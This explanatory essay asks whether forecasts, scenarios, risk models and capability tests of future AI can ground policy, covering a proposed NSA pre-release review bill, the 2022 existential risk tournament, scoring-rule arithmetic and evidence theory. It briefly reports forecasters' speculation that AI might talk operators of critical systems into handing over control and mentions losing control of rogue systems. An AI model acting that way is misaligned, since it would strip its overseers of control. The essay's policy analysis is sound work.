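# Is analysing the risks of future AI speculation, or a necessary basis for policy?

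## The two positions and the kinds of analysis they argue about

AI risk analysis is any systematic attempt to work out what harm future AI could do, how that harm would come about, how likely it is and what would reduce it. Researchers, forecasting groups, AI companies and governments produce it, and legislators have begun to write rules that rely on it. Critics regard most of it as speculation that nobody can check and that has more political influence than it deserves. Defenders answer that some decisions have to be made before any harm has happened, so somebody has to work out in advance what could happen.

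The American AI Security Act, which Representatives Josh Gottheimer and Mike Lawler introduced in the US Congress on November 10, 2026, shows how hard the question is to avoid. The bill would require developers of certain powerful AI models to give the National Security Agency (NSA) access before releasing a model or a substantially modified version. According to MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*, the NSA would have 30 days, extendable by 30 more, to look for capabilities that could enable serious cyberattacks or help someone make chemical, biological or radiological weapons. A developer could generally release the model only after acting on the NSA's recommendations, unless the government missed its deadline. The alternative is the voluntary approach in President Trump's executive order of June 2, which lets developers offer the government access for up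 to 30 days and expressly does not authorise mandatory licensing.

Both options involve assumptions about the future. A legislator who votes for mandatory review assumes that a future model could do serious harm soon after release, and that testers would find the danger in 30 or 60 days. One who prefers voluntary review assumes that the developer of a dangerous model would submit it voluntarily, or that the danger is slight, or that hospitals and power companies could cope. Past releases give some guidance, but the law would apply to models that nobody has built yet.

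### Forecasts, scenarios, risk models and capability tests

A forecast is a statement, usually with a probability, that something will happen by a given date, and people can later mark it right or wrong. On Metaculus, a website that scores people's predictions, more than 1,300 forecasters together gave a 96% chance to "human-machine intelligence parity" before 2040. If 2040 arrives without parity, that would not prove the 96% wrong, because events with a 4% chance sometimes happen. Only a long run of forecasts can show whether events that a forecaster rates at 96% happen about 96% of the time.

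A forecast can also come true and still mislead. The Metaculus question defines parity by performance on graduate exam questions in mathematics, physics and computer science. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, Princeton computer scientists whose essays supply much of the critic's side, discuss the question in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*. They agree with the 96% forecast but think the definition is too narrow for the number to mean much for policy.

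Forecasters arrive at their numbers in several ways, each with its own weak point. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a report for the US research organisation RAND, go through them:

- Surveys of experts depend heavily on wording. AI researchers surveyed in 2023 gave 2047 as the median date for machines that outperform humans at every task, and 2116 for the full automation of labour.
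- Prediction platforms need questions that somebody can settle, which pushes them towards narrower targets and therefore earlier dates.
- Some models project when computing power will match an anchor, typically the computing capacity of the human brain, and estimates of that capacity differ by orders of magnitude.
- Extending a measured trend assumes that the trend continues, so the method cannot foresee a breakthrough or a plateau.

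A scenario is a connected account of one way events could go. Its writers want readers to think it through, and it need not be the likeliest course. *AI 2027*, which Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues published in April 2025, traces one path from the AI of that year through the automation of AI research to very rapid gains in capability. The claim in a scenario is that its steps hang together: given this, that could follow. It fails if one of the links could not happen, or if people and governments would not behave as the story needs them to. It can also be sound and still a poor guide, if planners read it alone and neglect futures that call for different preparations. A different turn of events does not by itself refute it, unless its writers put dates or odds on the story. Those parts are then forecasts. (Kokotajlo's group did publish a separate timelines forecast alongside *AI 2027*.)

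A risk model breaks a harm into a chain of steps, running from a capability or an actor to the damage, so that people can study or block each step. Take a biological attack by someone who uses AI. The attacker needs information, materials, specialised equipment and the practical know-how that people pick up in a laboratory and rarely write down. Kapoor and Narayanan list much the same steps in the Knight Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (May 2026). If an attack needs all four, the chance that an attempt succeeds is a product:

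P(success) = P(information) × P(materials) × P(equipment) × P(know-how)

Each factor is the chance of clearing that step given that the attacker has cleared the ones before it. As an invented example, suppose half of all attempts get past the information step, and AI raises that to all of them. The chance of success doubles, however small it was. If better screening of orders for synthetic DNA also cuts the materials factor to a tenth, the chance of success falls to a fifth of its original value. A risk model goes wrong when the chain leaves out a route to the harm, or when one change makes several steps easier at once, as would happen if AI could also guide a novice through the laboratory work.

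A capability test measures what an existing model can do under set conditions. The research organisation METR gives AI agents tasks, records how long each takes a human professional, and reports the length of task at which an agent succeeds half the time. In December 2025 it estimated this length at nearly five hours for Claude Opus 4.5, a model from the company Anthropic. Such a result is misleading if the tasks differ from the work that matters, or if the answers were in the model's training data. Sarma and colleagues cite a study in which GPT-4 could guess missing answer options in a widely used exam benchmark 57% of the time, which suggests the test may have been in its training data. The NSA reviews in the Gottheimer bill would consist largely of capability tests.

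Published work often mixes these kinds of analysis. METR's measurements, for example, become a forecast when someone extends the trend. The length of tasks that agents can complete doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2025. If that pace held, agents could carry out week-long projects by the late 2020s. RAND's report of April 2026 used the faster pace of recent data and put the date as early as late 2026 or early 2027. Both forecasts start from the same measurements but assume different rates of growth. The strength of an objection therefore depends on which kind of analysis it addresses. The lack of any precedent is a serious objection to an estimated probability of human extinction, but it hardly weakens a measurement of what a model has already done.

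### The critic's argument

Put together mainly from Narayanan and Kapoor's essays, the case against resting policy on AI risk analysis runs like this.

1. The outcomes that matter most have no precedent and no tested theory. An insurer can estimate the risk of a car crash from the past crashes of similar drivers. Such a set of similar past events is a reference class, and there is none for the loss of control over a superintelligent machine.
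2. The analyses seldom show which action would change the outcome. An official who hears that a catastrophe has a 20% chance still doesn't know whether a licensing law would make it 10% or 30%. Even the direction may be in doubt: keeping powerful AI in few hands might contain a rogue system, but it also makes many users depend on the same few models, so that one flaw or theft does more damage.
3. The people who make the analyses share assumptions and interests. Those who believe that AI can change the world are likelier to become AI researchers, and those who already worry about extinction may be likelier to take up forecasting it. Averaging their answers leaves the common bias in place.
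4. A government that restricts people owes them reasons they can accept. It should not limit anyone's freedom on the strength of contested beliefs that reasonable people can reject.
5. Policy should therefore rest on observed evidence and on resilience, the capacity of a society or system to withstand harm and recover, whatever caused it.

The argument from weak analysis to restraint in policy depends on the demand for acceptable reasons. Without that demand, a government could accept every criticism of the analyses and still act on its best guess. In *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay that the Knight Institute published in April 2025, Narayanan and Kapoor contrast a licence requirement for certain models with more funding for defences against AI risks. The licence requirement needs stronger justification because it restricts freedom and the funding does not.

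Their 2026 essay turns this into a scale of how "extraordinary" a measure is. A measure ranks higher if it is precautionary, meaning that it restricts an activity because of harm that is anticipated but not yet observed, if it burdens people who are not directly responsible for the harm, as when a developer faces requirements because criminals might misuse its product, or if the executive bypasses the normal process of government. The more of these features a measure has, the stronger the case for it must be. Kapoor and Narayanan rate voluntary evaluations before release fairly low on the scale. A compulsory review passed by Congress would presumably rank higher, since it would have the first two features but not the third.

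Governments can still do a lot under this conclusion. They can adopt evidence-seeking policies, whose main purpose is to produce information, such as a duty to report incidents or legal protection for whistleblowers. They can also build resilience, which in the biological case means screening DNA orders and tracking dangerous materials. These measures would help even against an attacker who did not use AI. Narayanan and Kapoor want all such policies to be what they call robust, meaning that they work acceptably under many different assumptions about the future, including the assumption that their supporters were wrong.

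### The defender's argument

Defenders write from several starting points, and no single text sets out the whole case. A fair reconstruction is this.

1. Some harms may be severe, irreversible or faster than institutions can respond. If AI systems took over much of AI research, years of progress could happen inside a company within months, before outsiders saw much of it.
2. Evidence can arrive late, and what arrives can be biased. Companies hold the best data on how far AI already speeds up their own research. News reports supply the main public database of AI incidents, so it records what journalists found worth covering.
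3. Waiting also rests on a view of the future. A government that puts off retraining programmes until jobs disappear is betting that the jobs will disappear slowly.
4. An imprecise analysis can still improve a choice. Defence planners prepare for a war over Taiwan without agreeing on how likely one is.
5. Some analysis of what AI could do must therefore come before the evidence of harm, and policy has to draw on it.

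Critics accept part of this argument. Narayanan and Kapoor write that, for existential risks, concrete evidence may come too late. The premise about waiting also applies to their own work, because *AI as Normal Technology* predicts that the large economic and social effects of AI will take decades to arrive. Its policy advice rests partly on that prediction, though Narayanan and Kapoor also recommend measures that they expect to help if they turn out to be wrong.

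The conclusion is only that analysis should come before the harm. It leaves open which policy the analysis will support. For example, a careful risk model could show that a proposed restriction would achieve nothing.

### Strong and moderate versions

The strong version of the critic's position is that public policy should respond only to harms that AI has already been shown to cause. Narayanan and Kapoor come close to this when they agree with the scholars Marchant and Stevens that risk analysis and precaution, the two approaches that operate before harm occurs, suit AI poorly because its risks are so hard to establish before deployment. The rest of their work is more moderate. They reject probabilities of extinction as a basis for policy, though not as an academic exercise, and they accept forecasts of milestones, such as benchmark scores or economic effects, because forecasters can build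 up a record on those. They also recommend early-warning systems, which would make little sense if governments should not consider harms in advance.

The strong defender holds that existing analyses are good enough to act on directly, even with drastic measures. One argument for this is that a 1% chance of a catastrophe that kills billions is an enormous expected loss, so stopping AI development could look like a small sacrifice by comparison. Another argument relies on confidence in a particular forecast. In *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, a reply to Narayanan and Kapoor, Kokotajlo's AI Futures Project expects AI to enter a loop of self-improvement within 2 to 10 years, and thinks the resulting systems would make the critics' reasons for calm irrelevant.

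RAND's report is a moderate defence. Sarma and colleagues (who disclose that language models drafted most of their text, under human direction and checking) value forecasts as aids to planning for a range of futures. They rate several common signals by how consistent and independent they are, not by accuracy. Trends in computing power and the general shift of estimates towards earlier dates rate high, while predictions of a specific date rate low because they lack a track record and small changes in the assumptions change the result greatly. *Radical Optionality* is also moderate, and argues that governments should prepare to regulate by building capable institutions with flexible powers and access to information. Like some critics of risk analysis might, it faults the precautionary principle for offering little guidance about what to regulate.

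The moderates hold fairly similar views on testing new models. Kapoor and Narayanan think that voluntary evaluations, if done well, could give defenders time to prepare, and Sarma and colleagues want people with trusted access to run security tests before deployment. It is harder to settle whether a bad result may keep a model off the market. Anthropic has circulated a draft bill that addresses this question, as CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers* reported in October 2026, citing Politico. Under the bill, the government could block a model only over a foreseeable, imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of death or serious injury to more than 50 people, and a federal judge would have to order the suspension. The judge would have to rely on a forecast, because the harm would not have happened yet.

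## Probabilities for events that have never happened

A judge deciding whether to suspend a model under Anthropic's draft bill would have a particular model and some test results to examine. Someone estimating the chance that AI will cause human extinction by 2100 has much less evidence. The systems that might cause it do not exist yet, nothing like it has ever happened, and nobody would be alive afterwards to check the forecast. Researchers still collect such estimates, and politicians quote them. The estimates often differ by a factor of a hundred or more, so it is fair to ask what they measure.

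### The tournament of 2022

The most elaborate attempt to collect such probabilities is the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which the Forecasting Research Institute ran from June to October 2022. According to the institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, 169 people took part. Eighty were experts, 32 of them in AI and the others in biological, nuclear and climate risks or in long-run risks generally. The rest were superforecasters, people with a record of accurate forecasts. Participants gave probabilities for dangers from AI, nuclear weapons and pathogens, and answered dozens of shorter-run questions. They wrote down their reasons and worked in teams, and in the later stages experts and superforecasters tried to persuade each other.

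Forecasting tournaments normally pay for accuracy, but nobody can yet check the accuracy of a forecast about 2100. Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022) had pointed out this problem a few months earlier in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*. The organisers therefore offered bonuses to participants who wrote persuasive arguments and also accurately predicted the other participants' forecasts. This gives participants a reason to look for the truth, because someone who can't tell whether the others will forecast too high or too low does best to predict that they will be close to the truth.

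In their 2024 essay *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, Narayanan and Kapoor accept that this method, known as reciprocal scoring, has done as well as ordinary scoring in some settings, such as forecasts of the effects of Covid-19 policies, but they doubt that it would do so for AI extinction. The method works only if extra effort brings participants closer to the truth, and there may be too little evidence for effort to help. It also requires that participants have no easier way to guess what others will say. The 2022 medians are now public, so participants in a new tournament could start from those and adjust a little. Their answers might then agree more closely even if no one had learned anything.

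For AI-caused extinction by 2100, the middle half of each group gave answers in these ranges:

| Group | 25th percentile | Median | 75th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI experts | 0.25% | 3% | 12% |
| Superforecasters | close to 0 | 0.38% | 1% |

An AI expert at the upper quartile and a superforecaster at the lower quartile thus differed by a factor of at least 100. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* reports that the gap between experts and superforecasters was widest on AI and narrowest on nuclear war. Participants who gave high numbers for AI also tended to give high numbers for pathogens and nuclear weapons, which suggests that their answers reflected a general sense of the world's fragility as well as their views about AI.

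The experts were not a random sample of their fields either. About 42% of them had attended a meetup of effective altruists, a movement in which concern about existential risk is common, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. According to a commenter on the announcement, 51% of the experts dropped out, compared with 19% of the superforecasters. The 3% is therefore the median estimate of AI experts who were willing to spend months debating existential risk, and AI researchers at large might give a different number.

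Hardly any participants changed their minds. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, find this puzzling if the participants were patiently weighing evidence, but less so if they were looking for confirmation of their existing views, with no risk of being embarrassed by the outcome. In support, they report that the strongest believers in AI risk made especially extreme long-range forecasts but not short-range ones, and overestimated how worried the others were. The overestimation is decent evidence of bias. The difference between their long-range and short-range forecasts is weaker evidence, because it would also appear if they sincerely believed that dangerous systems were decades away.

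Participants who commented on the results offered more ordinary explanations. One had spent about 90 minutes on a single initial forecast about pandemics and often waited over a week for feedback, by which time the details were no longer fresh. Another doubted that anyone changes their mind on such complicated questions in a comment thread. A better format might have shifted people's views more, so the tournament does not prove that discussion cannot resolve the disagreement.

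The wording of the question also affects the answer, at least among the public. *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain*, by the blogger titotal, describes a test that the Forecasting Research Institute ran on 912 college graduates. When the institute asked for a percentage, the median for AI-caused extinction by 2100 was 2%. In a follow-up survey, it first gave people from the sample some examples of rare events, such as a 1-in-300,000 chance of being killed by lightning, and then asked them to fill in the X in "1 in X". The median fell to 1 in 30 million, which is 600,000 times lower, so at least one of the two answers must be wildly wrong. An employee of the institute, commenting in a personal capacity, expected a smaller effect among the tournament's participants, most of whom had thought about probabilities or about these risks before. That seems likely, but nobody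 knows how much smaller the effect would be.

The Forecasting Research Institute then brought together 22 people who disagreed about AI, to find out why. The resulting paper, *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, reports that the "concerned" participants, all domain experts, put the chance of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100 at 20%, while the "sceptical" participants, mostly superforecasters, put it at 0.12%. The term "existential catastrophe" usually covers both extinction and the permanent ruin of humanity's prospects.

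*Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk* (Lohn, 2026), a brief for the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University, gives some of their reasons. The concerned group gave weight to past cases of more intelligent species driving less intelligent ones to extinction, and was more willing to trust theoretical arguments with several steps. The sceptics thought that sweeping changes tend to be slow. So much of the disagreement was about which past events resemble the development of AI and how far to trust an argument without data.

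### Past cases, theory and judgement

Narayanan and Kapoor think a forecaster can convince a sceptic in only three ways. The forecaster can point to how often similar things have happened, derive the probability from a theory of how the thing works, or ask the sceptic to trust the forecaster's judgement. They argue that there are no similar cases for AI extinction and no theory of it. That leaves judgement, which fails too because it must itself draw on cases or theory to be more than a hunch.

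Narayanan and Kapoor treat the lack of similar cases as a matter of degree. Past coin tosses are an excellent guide to the next one. Estimates of car accident risk might shift by 20% with the choice of data, which insurers can tolerate. For a Greek exit from the eurozone, an analyst could look at failed negotiations, withdrawals from international agreements or forced currency conversions, and each would give a different frequency. For human extinction caused by AI, people have proposed comparisons with the extinction of animal species, the industrial revolution and accidents with mass deaths. Narayanan and Kapoor answer that none of these helps establish whether superintelligent AI is possible or whether people would lose control of it.

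In a reply to the essay, a Metaculus employee objects that many serious risks have no clear reference class. Only one war has involved nuclear weapons, for example, but analysts still learn something about the risk of nuclear escalation by asking how particular events would change the odds. The reply also describes a Metaculus question, opened on December 11, 2021, on whether Russia would invade Ukraine. The forecasters' combined probability rose from 34% on December 15 to 45% on January 28 and 70% on February 11, before Russia invaded on February 24. Meanwhile, the press was publishing confident articles that there would be no invasion.

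The invasion forecast is a good example of what a probability can add to conflicting commentary, but it gives less support to forecasts of AI extinction. It had three advantages that those forecasts lack, since states have invaded their neighbours many times, troops were visibly gathering, and the question was settled within three months.

Even a large set of past cases may not help if the event lies far outside it. titotal takes a study of more than 13,000 terrorist attacks, in which the number of deaths follows a regular statistical pattern, and extends the pattern to an attack that kills everyone. This gives a chance of 3 in a billion over 50 years, which titotal advises against taking seriously. The pattern holds over about three orders of magnitude and the extension covers another seven, so a slight downward bend in the curve would make the answer at least a thousand times smaller.

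Theory can sometimes supply a probability for an event nobody has observed. Scientists have seen thousands of small asteroid impacts and can work out from them how often larger ones should occur. Data from nuclear tests help them estimate how big an impact would have to be to darken the sky and ruin agriculture worldwide. Together these give a usable probability for such a disaster, because asteroids follow known physics. With AI, the unknowns are technological progress and how people respond to it.

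A reader of the essay adds that someone can estimate the natural risk from asteroids before asking how much deflecting them would help, but AI has no natural risk to estimate first. Companies make AI, and they already try to make it controllable because customers want products that do as they are told. Every estimate of the risk of extinction from AI therefore includes a guess about how hard people will try to prevent it. Two forecasters who agree on every technical question may still give very different numbers because one of them expects strict regulation.

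The nearest substitute for a theory is a risk model, but small disagreements about its steps multiply. If a catastrophe needs six steps and each has a 50% chance given the ones before, the total probability is 1.6%. At 70% a step it is 12%, and at 90% it is 53%. In 2015 the statistician Nate Silver gave Donald Trump a 2% chance of winning the Republican nomination by assuming that he had a 50% chance of surviving each of six stages. titotal suggests that Silver overlooked the connection between the stages. Whatever carries a candidate through the early ones also makes him more likely to pass the later ones, so the chances Silver used for the later stages were too low.

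Even a good model can't establish the probability for certain, because the model may be wrong. Narayanan and Kapoor quote the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who argues that this possibility often dominates the estimate when the risk is small and poorly understood. As an invented example, suppose a model puts a risk at one in a million, but there is a 1% chance that the model is badly mistaken and the risk is really 10%. The overall risk is then about one in a thousand, and nearly all of it comes from the 1% and the 10%, which the model did not supply.

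That leaves judgement. When Narayanan and Kapoor read the tournament forecasters' reasons, they found hardly any quantitative models, especially for what would happen once powerful AI existed. The forecasters speculated that AI might talk the operators of critical systems into handing over control, or cool the planet to make computers run faster, or go into space for resources and leave people alone. Narayanan and Kapoor object that a percentage makes such speculation look like the result of a calculation.

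The Metaculus employee replies that people who refuse to give numbers use words like "negligible" instead, which readers understand in very different ways. Numbers also let us see how two people would react to the same news. The employee imagines a sceptic who puts existential risk from AI at one in a million and a worrier who puts it at 10%. An AI-assisted cyberattack then shuts down the American power grid for a day. The sceptic, who had given such an attack a 1% chance, raises their estimate of existential risk to one in a thousand. The worrier, who had given it an 80% chance, raises theirs only to 10.2%.

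The example supports using numbers, perhaps more than its author intended, because the sceptic's numbers contradict each other. A person who gives the attack a 1% chance, and would put the risk at one in a thousand after it, must already accept a risk of at least 0.01 × 0.001, or one in 100,000. That is ten times the sceptic's starting estimate of one in a million. Nobody could have noticed the contradiction if the sceptic had said "negligible" and "somewhat worrying" instead. The worrier's numbers are consistent, but they could still be far too high.

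Numbers do not always communicate well, either. Experts were bewildered when Lina Khan, then chair of the US Federal Trade Commission, called herself a techno-optimist because she put the probability of an AI catastrophe at only 15%. Narayanan and Kapoor comment that this is about a thousand times higher than any probability they would call techno-optimistic. This implies a limit of around 0.015%, so even they find it hard to avoid using a number.

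Another reader of the essay asks whether, if nobody can estimate the risk, anyone can be sure that it is low or that restricting AI development would be a mistake. Yet the essay states that restrictions are unnecessary and likely to increase existential risk. The Metaculus employee asks, "by how much?" A footnote in the essay partly answers this by placing the burden of proof on those who use high estimates to argue for restrictions. That may be right as a rule for governments, but it gives no reason to think that the risk is small. If the extinction estimates are worthless, they support neither alarm nor reassurance, and the claim that restrictions would increase existential risk needs its own evidence.

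### Can a track record expose an inflated estimate?

Narayanan and Kapoor use a calculation to argue that a forecaster's track record does not justify trusting an unexplained probability for a very unlikely event. People often rely on track records when a forecaster cannot explain a number.

In one thought experiment, two forecasters know the true probability of every event they are asked about, and these probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1. The exact forecaster always reports the true probability. The cautious forecaster does the same, except that he never goes below 1%. If an event has a one-in-a-million chance, he says 1%, which is 10,000 times too high. How many questions would it take for the exact forecaster to have a 95% chance of the better score?

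The number of questions needed depends partly on the scoring rule. The logarithmic score is the logarithm of the probability the forecaster gave to what happened. Someone who says 1% loses about 0.01 points if the event does not occur and 4.6 points if it does. The Brier score is the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event occurs and 0 if it does not. Narayanan and Kapoor find that the exact forecaster would need on the order of a hundred million questions under the logarithmic score and a trillion under the Brier score.

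The reason is that the two forecasters differ on only one question in a hundred, and on those the difference is tiny. If ε is the cautious forecaster's floor, here 0.01, the exact forecaster's average advantage under the logarithmic score is about ε²/4, or 0.000025 points per question. Luck moves the score on a typical question by about half a point, and its effect on the average score shrinks only with the square root of the number of questions. The number of questions needed to detect the advantage therefore grows with 1/ε⁴, which is a hundred million here, or closer to two billion with the constants included. They conclude that systematic overestimation of such risks is "simply empirically undetectable".

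The result of this calculation depends mostly on the assumption that the two forecasters answer different questions. The exact forecaster may then get an unlucky set of events and the cautious one a lucky set, and it takes an enormous number of questions for that luck to even out. But in a tournament everybody answers the same questions. On 99 questions out of 100 the two give the same number and get the same score, so luck on those questions cancels. Their scores can differ only on questions with a true probability below 1%.

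This changes the result a great deal. The average advantage is still ε²/4, but the variance of the difference between the two scores falls from about 0.5 to about ε²/4. For a 95% chance that the exact forecaster comes out ahead, the average advantage must be about 1.645 times its standard error, which gives

N ≈ 1.645² × (ε²/4) / (ε²/4)² = 2.7 × 4/ε² ≈ 108,000

The total difference depends on a few surprising events, but the formula treats it as a bell curve. Accounting for this raises the number to roughly 140,000. Under the Brier score, the same reasoning gives about 100,000 instead of a trillion.

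Most of those questions are still a waste of time, because the forecasters agree on them. If the organisers ask only about events whose true probability is below 1%, about 1,400 questions are enough under the logarithmic score.

The number of events needed falls again if the true probabilities are far below 1%, which is the case that worries Narayanan and Kapoor. If the cautious forecaster gives 1% to each of 300 independent events and he is right, the chance that none of them occurs is 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%. So if none occurred, that would be respectable evidence that his 1% minimum is too high. Testing forecasts of 0.38%, the superforecasters' median for human extinction from AI, would take nearly 800 events by the same method. A serious forecasting project could collect that many, but it would have to make sure that the events were independent, since a hundred questions about the same war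 or technology may all turn out the same way for a single reason.

Overestimation of unlikely events is therefore detectable in general, but these events cannot show whether a forecaster overestimates the risk from AI. The 300 questions might be about bank failures, resignations and earthquakes. A forecaster could give those events probabilities ten times too high without making the same mistake about AI, or get them exactly right while knowing nothing about AI. The essay gives the example of a forecaster with an excellent record on elections who announces that aliens will land within a year. That record would not justify preparing for aliens. The reference-class objection therefore holds even with the better arithmetic, because a track record is evidence only for forecasts that resemble the ones in it. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the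 largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* gives a hint of this, reporting no correlation between accuracy on the tournament's short-run questions and beliefs about existential risk.

Narayanan and Kapoor also suspect that scoring rules push estimates upwards. Under the logarithmic score, a forecaster who says 0% to something that then happens receives an infinite penalty, so it seems safer to choose a number from the upper part of one's range. More exactly, they explain in a footnote, the rule rewards forecasters for reporting the average of the probabilities they consider possible. Someone who finds one in a million and 1% equally credible would therefore do best to report about 0.5%, which is thousands of times the lower figure.

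For a decision, however, the average is the right number to use, because a 50% chance of facing a 1% risk is a risk of half a percent. But a policymaker who sees only the average doesn't learn that the forecaster thinks a risk of one in a million is quite possible, or that better evidence might lower the estimate to almost nothing.

### Belief, plausibility and ignorance

Lohn proposes to report that missing information separately, using a branch of mathematics called evidence theory, or Dempster-Shafer theory. The brief explains the theory with a die. Someone has seen three of the six faces, one with a star and two blank. The other three could be anything. Questions about the next roll now have three sensible answers.

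- The evidence guarantees a star on one face of six. Lohn calls this share, 1/6, the *belief* in a star.
- Up to four faces could have stars, the known one and the three unseen ones. The *plausibility* of a star is therefore 4/6.
- One of the three visible faces has a star. If the hidden faces are like the visible ones, the *probability* of a star is 1/3.

The gap between 1/6 and 4/6 comes from ignorance of the hidden faces, not from the randomness of the roll. Looking at those faces would close it. Once all the faces are known, belief and plausibility both equal the ordinary probability.

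Applied to an expert, the method asks for three numbers that add up to one: the weight of evidence for a catastrophe (C), the weight of evidence against it (N), and ignorance (I). Belief is C. Plausibility is everything except the evidence against, or 1 − N. Lohn calculates the probability as C/(C + N), leaving ignorance out. Two very different states of mind can then produce the same 25%:

| C | N | I | Belief | Plausibility | Probability |
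|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.75 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 0.001 | 0.003 | 0.996 | 0.001 | 0.997 | 0.25 |

A minister who hears "25%" from two experts, one with the numbers in the top row and one with those in the bottom row, would be wrong to treat the estimates alike. The first expert claims to know all that matters and regards the rest as chance, so more research would change the estimate little and the minister may as well decide now. The second has almost no evidence either way, so a good study could move the estimate almost anywhere. That makes testing and monitoring worth paying for, and is a reason to prefer measures that are easy to reverse.

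The method also shows that the concerned and sceptical groups could give very different probabilities without disagreeing about the evidence for danger. Lohn gives their probabilities as 25% and 0.1%, a 250-fold difference, which is slightly wider than in the institute's own summary. If the concerned group held [0.0005, 0.0015, 0.998] and the sceptics [0.0005, 0.4995, 0.5], written in the order C, N, I, both groups would have the same belief in a catastrophe. They would disagree only about how strong the evidence against it is and how much remains unknown. Nobody asked the groups for these numbers, and Lohn thinks, from the reasons they gave, that their beliefs in a catastrophe probably did differ.

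The brief passes quickly over a weakness in the table. The 25% in the bottom row depends on the formula's assumption that the unknown part would divide between catastrophe and safety in the same ratio as the known part, which is a bold extrapolation from 0.4% of the evidence. Another common convention splits ignorance evenly, which would give the same expert a probability of about 50%. The choice of convention makes no difference to the top row. The single number is therefore least trustworthy where ignorance is greatest, which is perhaps the best argument for asking about ignorance.

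A plausibility of 0.997 means only that the expert sees hardly any evidence against the catastrophe. Experts may disagree about what counts as such evidence, for example whether humanity's survival of every previous technology weighs against extinction by AI, or whether AI is too different for that to matter. Someone who counts it will have a large N and a low plausibility, while someone who does not will put most of the weight on ignorance. The new vocabulary therefore does not resolve the reference-class dispute. titotal warns of a related mistake, assuming that ignorance about an event makes it fairly likely. A person may have no idea how to calculate the chance that Vladimir Putin will die next year by slipping on a banana peel, and still be right to think it tiny.

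Lohn acknowledges a more technical problem. Policymakers usually consult several experts, and evidence theory has more than one rule for combining their judgements. Suppose two experts are 15% and 20% confident that a catastrophe will happen. If the rest of their judgement is ignorance, each has some reason to expect a catastrophe and none to rule it out, so their combined belief rises to 32%, with a plausibility of 100%. If the rest is evidence against a catastrophe, the two experts partly contradict each other. Dempster's rule discards the contradiction and rescales what is left, which gives a belief and a plausibility of 4.2%. Yager's rule treats the contradiction as ignorance, which gives a belief of 3% and a plausibility of 32%.

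The same two percentages can yield a combined belief from 0.03 to 0.32, depending on how an analyst interprets them and which rule the analyst picks. Both rules also assume that the experts have independent evidence. Experts on AI risk mostly read the same papers, so treating their evidence as independent would count one argument several times. When experts share evidence, Lohn suggests logarithmic pooling, a form of averaging that gives a result between the experts' own answers.

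None of this makes the inputs more reliable. Lohn writes that belief and plausibility, like probability, are attempts to quantify the unknowable, and that they might be less accurate because analysts have had more practice with probabilities. The brief recommends only that policymakers keep asking how likely a catastrophe is, and also ask how strong the evidence is for it and against it. An expert can answer the two extra questions in plain words, and a minister who gets good answers has less need for the arithmetic.

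## How accurate AI forecasts have been

The people who estimated the risk of extinction in the 2022 tournament also answered questions about the next few years, and the answers to 38 of those questions are now known. Forecasters have since made checkable predictions about AI benchmarks, revenue and use at work. The results give some idea of how well people predict progress in AI, but much less of how well they predict harm.

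### Scoring a forecast

A forecaster is well calibrated if the events she rates at 80% happen about 80% of the time. But if it rains on three days in ten, someone who says "30%" every morning is perfectly calibrated without helping anyone decide when to take an umbrella. The Brier score, the squared difference between forecast and outcome, depends on both calibration and how well the forecaster tells wet days from dry ones. Lower scores are better.

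Suppose a forecaster gives 80% to each of ten events, and eight of them happen. Each of the eight adds (1 − 0.8)² = 0.04, and each of the other two adds (0 − 0.8)² = 0.64. Her average score is

(8 × 0.04 + 2 × 0.64) / 10 = 0.16

She would have scored 0.20 by saying 100% every time, and 0.25 by always saying 50%. One surprise can make a score much worse, since a forecaster who gives 2% to something that then happens scores 0.96 on that question.

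Forecasts also become less accurate the further ahead they look. The Hindustan Times article *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* cites a 2015 study in which superforecasters predicted events 300 days ahead as reliably as regular forecasters predicted events 60 days ahead. AI policy has to cover periods much longer than 300 days.

### The short-run questions of 2022

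The tournament's participants forecast AI scores on three benchmarks: MATH (competition mathematics), MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) and QuALITY (questions about long texts). They also forecast when an AI would win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad, which AI systems did in July 2025. The Forecasting Research Institute has published the probability each group assigned to the actual outcomes.

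| Outcome | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| MATH score | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| MMLU score | 7.2% | 25% |
| QuALITY score | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Olympiad gold | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

On the Olympiad question, these probabilities give Brier scores (lower is better) of about 0.95 for the superforecasters and 0.84 for the experts. A forecast of 50% would have scored 0.25. The experts did better on all four questions, but rapid improvement in language models drove all four results, so they are closer to a single surprise than to four independent ones.

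Forecasters had underestimated AI progress before. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) recounts that in 2021 the machine-learning professor Jacob Steinhardt asked professional superforecasters to predict progress on the MATH and MMLU benchmarks, and their predictions were too low. Forecasters' predictions were too low again in a follow-up contest for 2023.

The tournament's participants underestimated progress in AI, but they overestimated progress in climate technology. Superforecasters expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $4.50 a kilogram in 2024 and experts expected $3.50, but it cost $7.50. Both groups also greatly overestimated how much carbon dioxide machines would capture from the air. The experts were more optimistic than the superforecasters on both subjects, which made them more accurate about AI and less accurate about climate technology. They may therefore have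 done better on AI partly because specialists tend to expect progress in their own field.

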